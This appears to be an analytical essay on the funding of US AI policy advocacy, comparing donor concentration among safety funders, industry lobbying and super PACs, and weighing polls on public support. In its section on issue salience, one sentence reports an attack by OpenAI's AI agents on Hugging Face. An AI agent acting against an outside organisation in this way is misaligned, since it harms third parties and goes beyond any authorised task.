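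Counting lobbyists gives a better idea of how many payers there were. Tanglis and O’Grady (2026), in *Generative Influence*, searched federal disclosures for AI, data centres and self-driving vehicles, and found 304 clients in 2022 and 1,024 in 2025. The 2025 clients made 6,110 hires, counting a lobbyist once for each client, and companies and their trade groups made 5,016 of them. The US Chamber of Commerce, the largest client, hired 91 lobbyists, or 1.8% of the corporate total. The Herfindahl index cannot exceed the largest share, so the index for corporate AI lobbying was at most 0.018, a tenth of the level that competition agencies call highly concentrated.

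That figure overstates how varied the lobbying was. A lobbyist who mentioned AI once counts as much as one who worked only on AI, and some clients wanted contracts or research money and did not object to regulation. Many of the other clients had similar goals. ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* reported that lawmakers and lobbyists saw the absence of AI legislation as proof that the industry's campaign had worked.

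The industry may not have spent more than the safety funders. Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026) puts AI lobbying in 2025 at a record $130 million. Coefficient Giving alone published about $243 million of AI safety grants that year, excluding technical research. The lobbying figure leaves out advertising, corporate research and election spending, and the grant figure includes training programmes that involve no contact with legislators. Even so, the two sums suggest that AI safety policy groups were not poorly funded in 2025.

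### The committees that opposed stricter rules

Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, is a network of super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates, and must name their donors. The network wants a single federal framework that would override stricter state laws.

In April 2026 the network announced that it had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, which compiles election records, puts the super PACs' receipts at only $80.8 million.

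| Donor | Amount |
|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of Andreessen Horowitz | $50 million |
| Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, and his wife Anna | $25 million |
| Other named donors | About $0.9 million |
| No named donor | About $5 million |

The last row may be an internal transfer. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* records that the lead committee moved money to its Democratic arm, Think Big, $5 million at a time, so the $80.8 million probably counts one of those transfers twice. Excluding it, Andreessen and Horowitz supplied 66% of the money and the Brockmans 33%, and the Herfindahl index is 0.54, the same as for AI safety grants in 2025. The index falls to 0.27 if each of the four people counts as a separate donor, but the AI safety index treats Moskovitz and Tuna as one donor, and Andreessen and Horowitz gave equal sums on the same days.

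Two things probably explain the gap of about $64 million between the announcement and the filings. Some of the money was promised but not paid, since NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* describes the $140 million as committed. Some may have gone to Build American AI, the network's 501(c)(4) advocacy group, which does not have to name its donors. Even if small donors had given all of the missing $64 million, Andreessen and Horowitz would still have given 36% of the total.

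Innovation Council Action, a group aligned with President Trump, cannot be measured this way. It is also a 501(c)(4), and the $100 million reported in Fox News' *New pro-AI group backed by Trump allies plans $100M midterm spending push* in spring 2026 was planned spending. Almost three months after the launch, Transformer's *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?* found no spending in federal or state records. An officer had filed to dissolve the group in April and withdrawn the filing 11 minutes later. The group replied that reporting on its spending and structure remained accurate.

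Hashim (2026), in *Innovation Council's directors include execs at David Sacks' VC firm*, found that two of the Innovation Council's three directors were senior executives at Craft Ventures, the firm that Sacks founded. Sacks, who complained of a "Doomer Industrial Complex", publicly welcomed the group at its launch. Directors are not necessarily donors, but these are close links between Sacks and the group. Its funding is harder to trace than Open Philanthropy's ever was.

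Meta acted separately and concentrated on state elections. It planned to put $20 million into a California committee and $45 million into the American Technology Excellence Project, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). Meta may have been the only donor to both committees.

### The safety side's own election money

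Public First, the rival network, favours stricter rules. Former members of Congress Brad Carson and Chris Stewart lead its super PACs, and its parent, Public First Action, is another 501(c)(4). Public First Action said on 30 June 2026 that it had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic had announced $20 million of that in February and gave another $20 million in July.

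Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that half of the $80 million came from Anthropic. That is right only if the June total already included the July gift. Otherwise, the total had reached at least $100 million and Anthropic's share was at most 40%. Either way, Anthropic was the largest known donor, and the public cannot tell how many people gave the rest.

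Anthropic (2026) says that neither gift may be used to influence the election of any candidate. The restriction has a limited effect, because a group that uses Anthropic's money for public education can spend more of its other donations on campaigns. Anthropic's staff also gave directly to the super PACs. Citation Needed's *Public First* lists $3.2 million from staff, including $1 million from chief executive Dario Amodei, out of the $12.9 million that the committees had raised.

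Transformer, a sympathetic publication, criticized the secrecy. Its article *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* calculated that at least $5.5 million of the money Public First Action had passed to super PACs came from unnamed donors other than Anthropic. It is unknown whether Moskovitz or Tallinn was among them.

Public First, the safety network, said it spent more than $63 million on the midterms, while its main rival, Leading the Future, spent at least $54 million. Public First's total was nearly twice what the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave to the whole AI safety field in 2025. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, lost the Democratic primary for a congressional seat in the state after Public First spent $15 million backing him and Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat him.

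UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* describes a smaller third group, Guardrails Alliance, which opposes candidates backed by the AI industry and spent more than $1 million against two of them. Both large networks relied heavily on donors who had grown rich from AI or expected to.

### Foundations behind the civil-rights and ethics groups

The work on bias and accountability also began with money from a few technology fortunes. In 2017 LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman gave $10 million to launch the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund, according to the Observer. The Omidyar Network gave the same amount, the Knight Foundation gave $5 million, and the Hewlett Foundation and the investor Jim Pallotta gave $1 million each. Hoffman and the Omidyar Network each gave 37% of the $27 million, and the concentration index was 0.31, equivalent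 to about three equal donors.

The funding base broadened later. In November 2023, weeks after Politico's article on Open Philanthropy, ten foundations, including Ford, MacArthur, Omidyar, Packard and Open Society, promised more than $200 million for AI work in the public interest. In October 2025, a similar group of ten, led by MacArthur and Omidyar, launched Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million programme. The announcements gave totals but not each foundation's share, so the concentration index can't be calculated exactly. With ten donors it is at least 0.10, and it would be 0.28 if one gave half and the other nine split the rest evenly.

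A group could also draw on several of these foundations at once. When Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who had led AI ethics research at Google, founded the Distributed AI Research Institute in 2021, its first $3.7 million came from Ford, MacArthur, Open Society and the Kapor Center. Horizon, by contrast, had one funder in its first year. Older organisations such as the American Civil Liberties Union were even more financially secure, because members and other donors had funded them since long before AI became an issue.

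Funding on this side was also somewhat concentrated, though it came from ten donors. The same few foundations appear in most of the large commitments, so a map of grants like Weiss-Blatt's would show hubs here too. Foundations that pool their money also pool some of their decisions, so the ten donors act less independently. The sums were also smaller. Humanity AI's $100 million a year is a quarter of the AI safety grants Coefficient Giving published for 2025, and it also has to cover education, culture and work.

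### Why company money lasts longer

Companies lobby on AI because rules affect their profits. Meta's revenue in 2024 was about $165 billion, so a rule that cost it 0.1% of revenue would take $165 million a year, nearly seven times the $24.2 million it spent on all federal lobbying. A lobbying budget that pays for itself this easily tends to survive changes of management and bad years on the stock market. Federal lobbying by Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft stayed close to its 2022 level, at $67.7 million in 2023 and $71.1 million in 2024. Over the same period, AI safety groups lost the FTX Future Fund. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* reports that Meta, Alphabet, Nvidia and Andreessen Horowitz all raised their lobbying budgets again in 2025.

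A foundation loses no money when it stops funding a cause, so Good Ventures had no financial reason to return to the areas it had left by late 2024. Another funder with the same interest would not necessarily step in, whereas Microsoft would keep lobbying about AI if Amazon stopped. Tuna, quoted in the Observer, says she funds AI safety because companies have strong reasons to make AI powerful and no "comparable incentives" to make it safe. If she is right, AI safety work has to rely on philanthropy, which makes its funding unstable.

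The distinction applies less well to election money, because much of it comes from executives personally. Brockman told OpenAI's staff that he had no plans to give Leading the Future a second $25 million, calling it "so much of a distraction" (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). NDTV Profit attributes the decision to heavy pushback from employees after the Bores race. The decision did not change OpenAI's interest in the rules. In mid-October Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic funder, said through a spokesperson that he would not give again.

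Company money creates a conflict of interest, because the donor has a financial stake in the policy outcome. Andreessen Horowitz, for example, has billions of dollars in AI start-ups. Anthropic's gifts to the safety side are also company money, and they are open to Raji's objection that strict rules entrench large firms.

### How unusual was AI safety?

| Pool of money | Largest known share | Herfindahl index |
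|---|---|---|
| Corporate AI lobbying, 2025, by lobbyists hired | 1.8% (Chamber of Commerce) | At most 0.018 |
| AI ethics fund, 2017 | 37% (Hoffman and Omidyar, each) | 0.31 |
| Humanity AI, 2025 | Not published | At least 0.10 |
| Leading the Future, disclosed gifts | 66% (Andreessen and Horowitz) | 0.54 |
| Public First Action, 2026 | About 40–50% (Anthropic) | At least 0.16 |
| AI safety grants, 2025 | 72% (Coefficient Giving) | 0.54 |

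New, single-issue groups in technology policy often rely heavily on one or two donors. Cryptocurrency followed this pattern before AI. Its super PAC, Fairshake, spent $166 million on the 2026 midterms, and its main backers were Coinbase, Ripple and Andreessen Horowitz, according to Latin Times' *Who Is Andreessen Horowitz, the Silicon Valley Powerhouse Outspending Musk and Soros*. If those three gave nearly all of it, the index was at least about 0.33. Campaign finance reformers object to this funding model in general. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) reports more than $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors, and includes Anthropic in the same "incredibly small group" as OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz.

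The accusation that AI safety advocates had unusually few donors therefore fails when Leading the Future or its backers make it. It is stronger when the civil-rights groups make it, because more foundations funded them, and those foundations had mostly made their money outside AI.

The comparison with industry fails because Leading the Future was only one part of industry's political effort. Its donors dominated an election network, while other companies paid for trade associations, lobbyists and their own policy staff. Open Philanthropy was the main funder at several levels at once. If Andreessen and Horowitz had withdrawn in 2026, Leading the Future would have lost two-thirds of its money, but the Chamber of Commerce would still have had 91 lobbyists. CSET and Horizon had no comparable set of separately funded organizations behind them in 2023.

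## Does narrow funding mean a narrow constituency?

Critics such as Weiss-Blatt went from the donors to the public, arguing that a movement paid for from the top had no grassroots. Written out, their argument has three steps:

1. A few donors supplied most of the money for AI safety policy work.
2. Groups without many donors lack many supporters.
3. Policies without many supporters do not last.

The first step is probably right, although nobody knows Open Philanthropy's exact share of the policy funding. The other two depend on what counts as a supporter. Someone can support a policy by agreeing with it in a poll, changing their vote over it, or joining and giving money to a group that promotes it. A cause can have a very large number of supporters in polls even if very few people join or give money to a group.

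### What research on patrons found

Economic theory would predict few paying members for this cause, whatever the public thinks of it. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that large groups with a shared interest usually fail to organise, because each person gets the benefit whether or not they pay for it. If a law prevented an AI catastrophe, someone who had given $50 to the campaign for it would be no safer than a neighbour who had given nothing.

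In *The Origins and Maintenance of Interest Groups in America* (1983), the political scientist Jack Walker tried to explain why many citizen groups, which anyone can join whatever their occupation, exist. He surveyed more than 500 national associations that had members and worked on federal policy. Nearly nine in ten of the citizen groups had started with money from outside sources such as foundations, rich individuals or other organisations, compared with about a third of the groups representing businesses. Patrons also kept paying many citizen groups' running costs.

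Walker's result weakens the second step, because a trait shared by nearly all citizen groups can't separate the popular ones from the rest. Suppose 89% of citizen groups began with a patron and half have broad public support. Even if every group with narrow support began with a patron, 78% of the broadly supported groups would have too. Learning that a group began with a patron would raise the chance that its support is narrow from 50% to only 56%.

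That calculation covers start-up money for associations with members. Most AI safety policy groups have no members, and CSET relied on one donor for years after its launch. Long dependence on a single patron may be stronger evidence of narrow support than start-up money is, but Walker's figures don't show how much stronger.

*Resource Mobilization and Social Movements* (1977), by the sociologists John McCarthy and Mayer Zald, distinguishes a movement's adherents, who share its aims, from its constituents, who give it money or time. A movement can therefore have a few rich constituents and many adherents. McCarthy and Zald called constituents who don't stand to benefit "conscience constituents". The label fits Moskovitz imperfectly, since he would also gain from avoiding a catastrophe, though no more than anyone else would.

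McCarthy and Zald's theory also partly supports the critics. They thought "issue entrepreneurs" could define, create and manipulate grievances, which is close to what Sacks alleged. They also considered conscience constituents fickle, because such people care about many other things. Good Ventures' withdrawal from several kinds of work by late 2024 fits that description.

Theda Skocpol's work best supports the inference. *Diminished Democracy* (2003) traces how American federations with local chapters, regular meetings and dues gave way after the 1960s to advocacy groups run by professional staff, who raised money from foundations and mailing lists. Skocpol objects that these groups give supporters little to do beyond writing a cheque, so agreement rarely turns into pressure on legislators. She does not argue that the groups' causes are unpopular.

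### The lesson of the climate bill

Skocpol later applied the argument to a campaign that resembles AI safety policy work. In June 2009 the House of Representatives voted 219 to 212 for a bill that would have capped greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits. Senate leaders gave up on it a year later. In *Naming the Problem* (2013), Skocpol blames a strategy of bargaining among insiders. Large environmental groups had joined companies such as General Electric and DuPont in a coalition that worked out terms both sides could accept. The coalition had money, access and polls showing that most Americans wanted action. Opponents organised among Republican voters, so Republican politicians who supported the bill risked losing a primary election.

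She compares this with health care reform, which the same Congress passed. Health Care for America Now, a coalition of unions and community groups, ran field campaigns in most states and pressured wavering legislators. But a single foundation, the Atlantic Philanthropies, had given it more than $25 million. Both campaigns relied on large donors, and the health care campaign, which won, had spent much of its money on local organising. Skocpol's example therefore supports the third step better than the second.

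Two bills are a small sample, and the climate bill might have failed even with a mass movement behind it. The White House put health care first, the recession made voters wary of higher energy prices, and Democrats lost their sixtieth Senate vote in January 2010.

Campos and Schiff describe AI safety as an elite-led project and trace this to an early choice to treat the danger as a technical problem. That framing leaves the public with little to do, whereas someone worried about animal welfare can stop eating meat. They call the resulting movement very small, with far more experts than ordinary people. Without broad support, they say, people are unlikely to march, form local clubs or call their representatives. Their evidence on participation is from 2023.

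Their chapter also describes how Henry Spira, an animal welfare campaigner with few resources and no mass membership, got companies such as Revlon to change by running adverts and demonstrations against them while negotiating with their staff. Spira needed the public to dislike what the adverts revealed, but he didn't need many people to join anything, so opinion polls matter more than membership lists for a campaign like his.

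### How many people agree?

Most Americans told pollsters in 2023 that they wanted AI development to slow down, and most gave similar answers in 2026. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) published one of the most quoted early figures, from a YouGov survey for the AI Policy Institute, a polling group that favours a cautious approach. The later surveys came from organisations with no stake in the cause, including the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC (summarised in Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026), Quinnipiac University Poll (*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) and Fox News.

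| Poll | Date and sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute and YouGov | 18–21 July 2023, 1,001 voters | Slow down or speed up AI development? | 72% slow down, 8% speed up |
| AI Policy Institute and YouGov | As above | Should a federal agency regulate AI? | 56% for, 14% against |
| Fox News | 12–15 December 2025, 1,001 registered voters | Develop AI carefully to manage risks, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China? | About 80% carefully, 20% rapidly |
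| AP-NORC | 24–28 September 2026, 2,140 adults | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too fast, 8% too slowly |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September 2026, national poll of adults | What should US companies do? (four options) | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | As above | Require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if it slows development? | 86% for, 9% against |

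The 2023 and 2026 figures don't form a trend, because the polls asked different questions. The 72% from 2023 is 8 points higher than AP-NORC's figure, about twice the gap sampling error would explain, but 5 points lower than Quinnipiac's. AP-NORC asked people to judge the current pace and offered "about right" as an answer, which 27% chose, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Quinnipiac asked what companies ought to do.

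Fox's question about worry is better evidence of change. In December 2025, 63% of registered voters were extremely or very worried about AI, 7 points more than two years earlier. The share rose 13 points among voters under 30.

The AI Policy Institute wanted a particular answer from its polls in 2023, but the neutral polls suggest that it did not have to distort its questions much to get one. According to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*, Jack Clark of Anthropic thought the institute's figures showed a divergence between elite and popular opinion, with ordinary people much more cautious. If he was right, the donors' views were closer to the general public's than to those of other wealthy and well-connected people.

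People agree less about who should act. When Fox asked voters who should oversee AI, 28% chose the tech industry itself, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. The industry came first even though, two years earlier, 82% of respondents to a YouGov poll had said they did not trust tech executives to regulate AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well. A licensing law like the one proposed in 2023 would need people to accept a particular regulator, and these answers suggest that no regulator starts with majority support.

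Some answers also conflict. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from 16–18 September, found that most people wanted AI to develop more slowly and that most thought the United States must develop it faster than China. Very few wanted to stop it completely, whereas 30% in Quinnipiac's poll chose a stop that would last only until the systems' safety had been evaluated. Opponents of regulation could hope to exploit the contradiction by talking about China, but this has not worked very well so far. Fox's question mentioned the race, and respondents still favored caution by four to one.

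### How much do they care?

A voter can want slower AI development without considering it when voting. Pew Research Center asked registered voters how important each of 16 issues was to their vote in the 2026 congressional elections (*Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*, 2026). AI ranked eleventh, just above the size of the federal government, with 44% calling it very important, compared with 84% for the economy.

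David Shor, a Democratic data analyst, gave AI a lower position in October 2026. He said it was 22nd out of 39 in his ranking of issues by importance to voters, roughly level with crime, in an answer reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi. In the Yale Youth Poll that spring, AI came near the bottom of 30 issues, at 24%, compared with 84% for the cost of living.

Pew's 44% may overstate how many votes AI could change, because respondents could call every issue very important. It also doesn't show whether they want more or fewer rules, since an investor in chip companies might call AI very important and want fewer. If 44% of people think AI is very important and 64% think it is moving too fast, the share who think both could be anywhere from 8% to 44%. A single survey that asked both questions could narrow this range.

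However, salience was rising fast. Shor said it had increased as much in one week as in the whole year before. The rise followed Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and a July attack by OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Donors arranged neither event. Attention driven by news can fade when the coverage does, so a poll taken in a quiet month of 2027 would be a better guide to lasting interest.

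Elected officials responded before voters did. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told Intelligencer that he used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention. In autumn 2026, a meeting planned with one representative drew about six, who came in asking how much time was left. Good Ventures had stopped funding Soares's institute by late 2024, so the main donor's approval evidently wasn't why the lawmakers came.

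Pew's figures also show a gap between the parties. Among people who planned to vote for Democratic candidates, 54% called AI very important, and it ranked ninth. Among supporters of Republican candidates, 34% did, and it ranked twelfth. Three years earlier, the AI Policy Institute had found that three-quarters of both Democrats and Republicans thought AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence. The questions differ, but the AP-NORC poll also found a partisan gap, with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans saying that AI was developing too quickly.

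### Who joins, signs or marches?

The share of people who give organised support is much smaller than any of these percentages, and there is no reliable count of the AI safety groups' dues-paying members or small donors. Federal election filings could partly fill this gap, because campaign committees report the combined value of small gifts without having to name each donor. But small donors to a candidate who favours AI rules may be giving for other reasons.

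Signatures are easier to find and take almost no effort to give. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter calling for a pause got more than 30,000. Its October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, got more than 100,000. Even if all of the statement's signatories were American, they would be about 0.04% of US adults.

More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter on AI safety in July 2026. If the companies employed 20,000 people between them, the signatories would be a small minority, 5.5% of the workforce. But slower development could cost these people money and harm their careers, so their signatures are more convincing than those of people with nothing to lose. More employees probably agreed with the letter than signed it. According to thezvi, companies discourage current employees from discussing extinction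 risk, mostly through social pressure, and most of those who speak publicly have already left.

AI safety protests have been small. PauseAI's demonstration outside Google DeepMind's London office in June 2025 drew a few dozen people, while the organisers of the September 2019 climate strikes claimed about four million participants on the first day.

Some members of the public have paid to hear the argument. Soares and Yudkowsky's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, was a New York Times bestseller, and Representative Greg Casar said it persuaded him of the danger. *The AI Doc*, a 2026 documentary, did worse, taking in about $713,000 at the American box office from roughly 64,000 tickets.

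By this measure the critics are largely right. Millions of people agreed with the cause of AI safety, but as far as anyone can tell, only thousands did anything about it. Walker's and Olson's work suggests that many causes look like this early on, but that doesn't mean this one will grow. Wide news coverage and rising salience should have made the autumn of 2026 an unusually good time to recruit, so membership figures for 2027 will help show whether it can.

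### Do the public and the donors fear the same things?

If people mostly fear cheating, bias and job losses, as Adelstein told Roytburg, the donors can't simply cite public unease as support for their own priorities. An October 2026 poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos is a partial check on that claim. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* gives the share of Americans who saw a high risk of each outcome.

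| Outcome | Share seeing a high risk |
|---|---|
| AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% |
| Loss of many jobs | 65% |
| People unable to make their own decisions without AI | 62% |
| More economic inequality | 54% |
| Human extinction | 33% |

Adelstein was right about jobs, since about twice as many people rated job loss a high risk as said the same of extinction. But the most common fear was hacking, which donors worry about too. Campos and Schiff say the movement exists to reduce extreme risks, including AI-assisted cyberattacks. The public and the donors both fear the more dangerous forms of misuse, but their concerns diverge on jobs and inequality.

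A Quinnipiac poll found a similar division, with 52% of respondents more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% more concerned about AI agents acting on their own. The donors funded work on both misuse, such as AI-assisted biological weapons, and autonomous AI. The public seems more worried about misuse, though the third who worry more about autonomous AI are still a large group.

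How many people fear extinction depends heavily on the wording.

| Question | Source and date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Could AI eventually threaten the existence of the human race? | AI Policy Institute, July 2023 | About 75% |
| Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | 73% |
| Very or somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival | Shor, October 2026 | 64% |
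| Very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | 38% |
| High risk of human extinction from AI | ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos, October 2026 | 33% |

The higher figures are the shares of people who think the danger is possible, and the lower ones are the shares who take it very seriously. So advocates who quote 73% and critics who say only a minority is alarmed can both be reporting the polls correctly.

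Voters don't always separate these fears. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his chief concern was losing his job to self-driving lorries. He then brought up the film *The Terminator* and said people relate to it. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers.

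Data centres may be the most politically charged AI issue, and safety donors have had little to do with it. In Pew's survey, 61% of registered voters disliked political leaders' support for building data centres near them, and only 8% liked it. Even among supporters of Republican candidates, about three times as many disliked it as liked it. Residents can object to a data centre over electricity prices, water or noise without having any opinion about superintelligence. An alliance between them and AI safety groups might slow development, but the safety groups would have to spend time on issues their donors had not funded them to work on.

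### Did donations create the distrust?

Sacks's figures for the share of people who saw more benefit than harm in AI, 83% in China and 39% in the United States, match those in a 2024 Ipsos survey of 32 countries, which Stanford's *AI Index* for 2025 reported. Ipsos asked about products and services that use AI, and warnings about extinction have little bearing on that question. Its Chinese respondents were also more urban and educated than the general population, which probably raised the Chinese figure.

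One result from the same survey series is awkward for Sacks. The share of Americans who saw more benefit than harm rose from 35% in 2022 to 39% in 2024, while the movement became prominent and Open Philanthropy expanded its policy grants. If the money was meant to make Americans hate AI products, it was not working during that period.

Sacks could reply that optimism would have risen faster without the campaign, and the *AI Index* offers some evidence for this. Optimism rose by 8 points in Canada and Britain and by 10 in France and Germany, on average 5 points more than in the United States. But the report picked out those four countries because their increases were large, which exaggerates the difference. Britain also had active AI safety institutes and hosted the 2023 summit, yet optimism there rose twice as fast as in the United States. Even if donations explained the whole 5-point difference,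 they would account for about a ninth of the 44-point gap with China.

People in countries where the donors spent little held similar views. In the 2024 Ipsos survey, 36% of people in the Netherlands and 40% in Canada saw more benefit than harm in AI. In a 25-country survey that Pew published in 2025, about half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, and so were about half of Italians, Brazilians and Greeks. Open Philanthropy had no large AI policy programme in Italy, Brazil or Greece.

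General trust in institutions looks like a better explanation. A KPMG study published in February 2023 and cited by Axios found that 86% of people in China had confidence in their government's ability to regulate AI, against 49% in the United States. The figure was 47% in Japan, which was never a focus of the AI safety donors, and 70% in India. The 37-point gap between China and the United States predates the open letters and policy grants of 2023.

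Americans' unease about AI also predates most of the funding. In 2015, the year before Karnofsky built up Open Philanthropy's AI programme, Monmouth University found that 44% of Americans were at least somewhat worried that intelligent machines could one day threaten humanity's existence. By January 2023 the share was 55%. Donors had spent several hundred million dollars by then, but mainly on research and training that few people would have encountered. *The Terminator*, which Theusch remembered, came out in 1984, sixteen years before Yudkowsky founded his institute.

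Donations might have moved opinion substantially only in the first half of 2023. In Pew's earlier surveys, the share of people who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life was 37% in 2021, 38% in December 2022 and 52% in August 2023. The pause letter and the extinction statement both came out between the last two surveys, from organisations that depended on the donors' money. But so many people were using ChatGPT, released in November 2022, and reading about its mistakes that national polls cannot separate the two influences.

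Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety grants more than tripled between 2024 and 2025, and the field received far more money than in 2023. Yet Pew found that 51% of respondents were more concerned than excited about AI in 2024, and 50% in 2025. If donations were driving public concern, it should have kept rising with them. Donors may have helped spread worry about extinction in 2023, which McCarthy and Zald's theory allows for. But they are unlikely to have created the general distrust Sacks complained about, which also covers jobs and the companies themselves. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

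### Do policies without organised supporters last?

The third step is too strong as a general rule. In 1966 Congress passed the law that created federal safety standards for cars, though no large association of drivers had demanded it. The law followed a book by the lawyer Ralph Nader and a scandal over General Motors' attempts to discredit him. The political scientist James Q. Wilson called this kind of lawmaking "entrepreneurial politics". Its benefits are spread over everybody while its costs fall on one industry, so it needs a skilled campaigner and an angry public at the right moment.

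A policy can create supporters as well as result from their efforts. Car safety standards survived partly because they gained defenders later. In 1981 the Reagan administration cancelled a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts. State Farm, an insurance company that paid for injuries, sued, and in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that the government had not justified the change. Walker found something similar in his survey, where more than half of the groups representing older people had started after 1965, the year Congress created Medicare.

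A large membership doesn't guarantee that a law the group backs will survive either. AARP, which had tens of millions of older members, backed a 1988 law that extended Medicare's coverage of catastrophic illness. Many older people discovered that they would pay extra taxes for it, and Congress repealed the law the following year. AARP's members had joined for magazines, discounts and insurance as much as for its politics, and its leaders had misjudged what the members wanted.

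The one clear case of an AI policy failing to last is President Biden's executive order, which Trump revoked after less than fifteen months. Its legal form probably mattered more than its level of support, since a president can cancel an order alone, while repealing a law takes majorities in both chambers of Congress. A mass movement behind the order would have made it more embarrassing to revoke, but Trump had campaigned on doing so.

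State AI laws have fared better so far, and their defenders mostly came from outside the AI safety movement. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from Trump's budget bill. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who led the effort, wanted to protect laws covering children and musicians, and no AI safety donor had to organise the musicians. Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* reports a December 2025 poll of 2,257 likely voters by the advocacy group Demand Progress, which opposed the ban. In it, 68% of independents and 61% of Democrats said that support for such a ban would count against a Democratic member of Congress, though people overstate how much one issue will change their vote.

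Party loyalty may be a bigger threat to AI rules than the small number of donors. In Pew's 2026 survey, 66% of people supporting Democratic candidates called environment and climate policy very important to their vote, against 15% of those supporting Republicans. The gap for AI was 20 points, less than half as wide. Climate rules have changed with almost every change of party in the White House, and AI rules could too if the gap keeps growing. Donors who want AI rules to last have a reason to support conservative groups, though Good Ventures considered itself the wrong funder for such groups.
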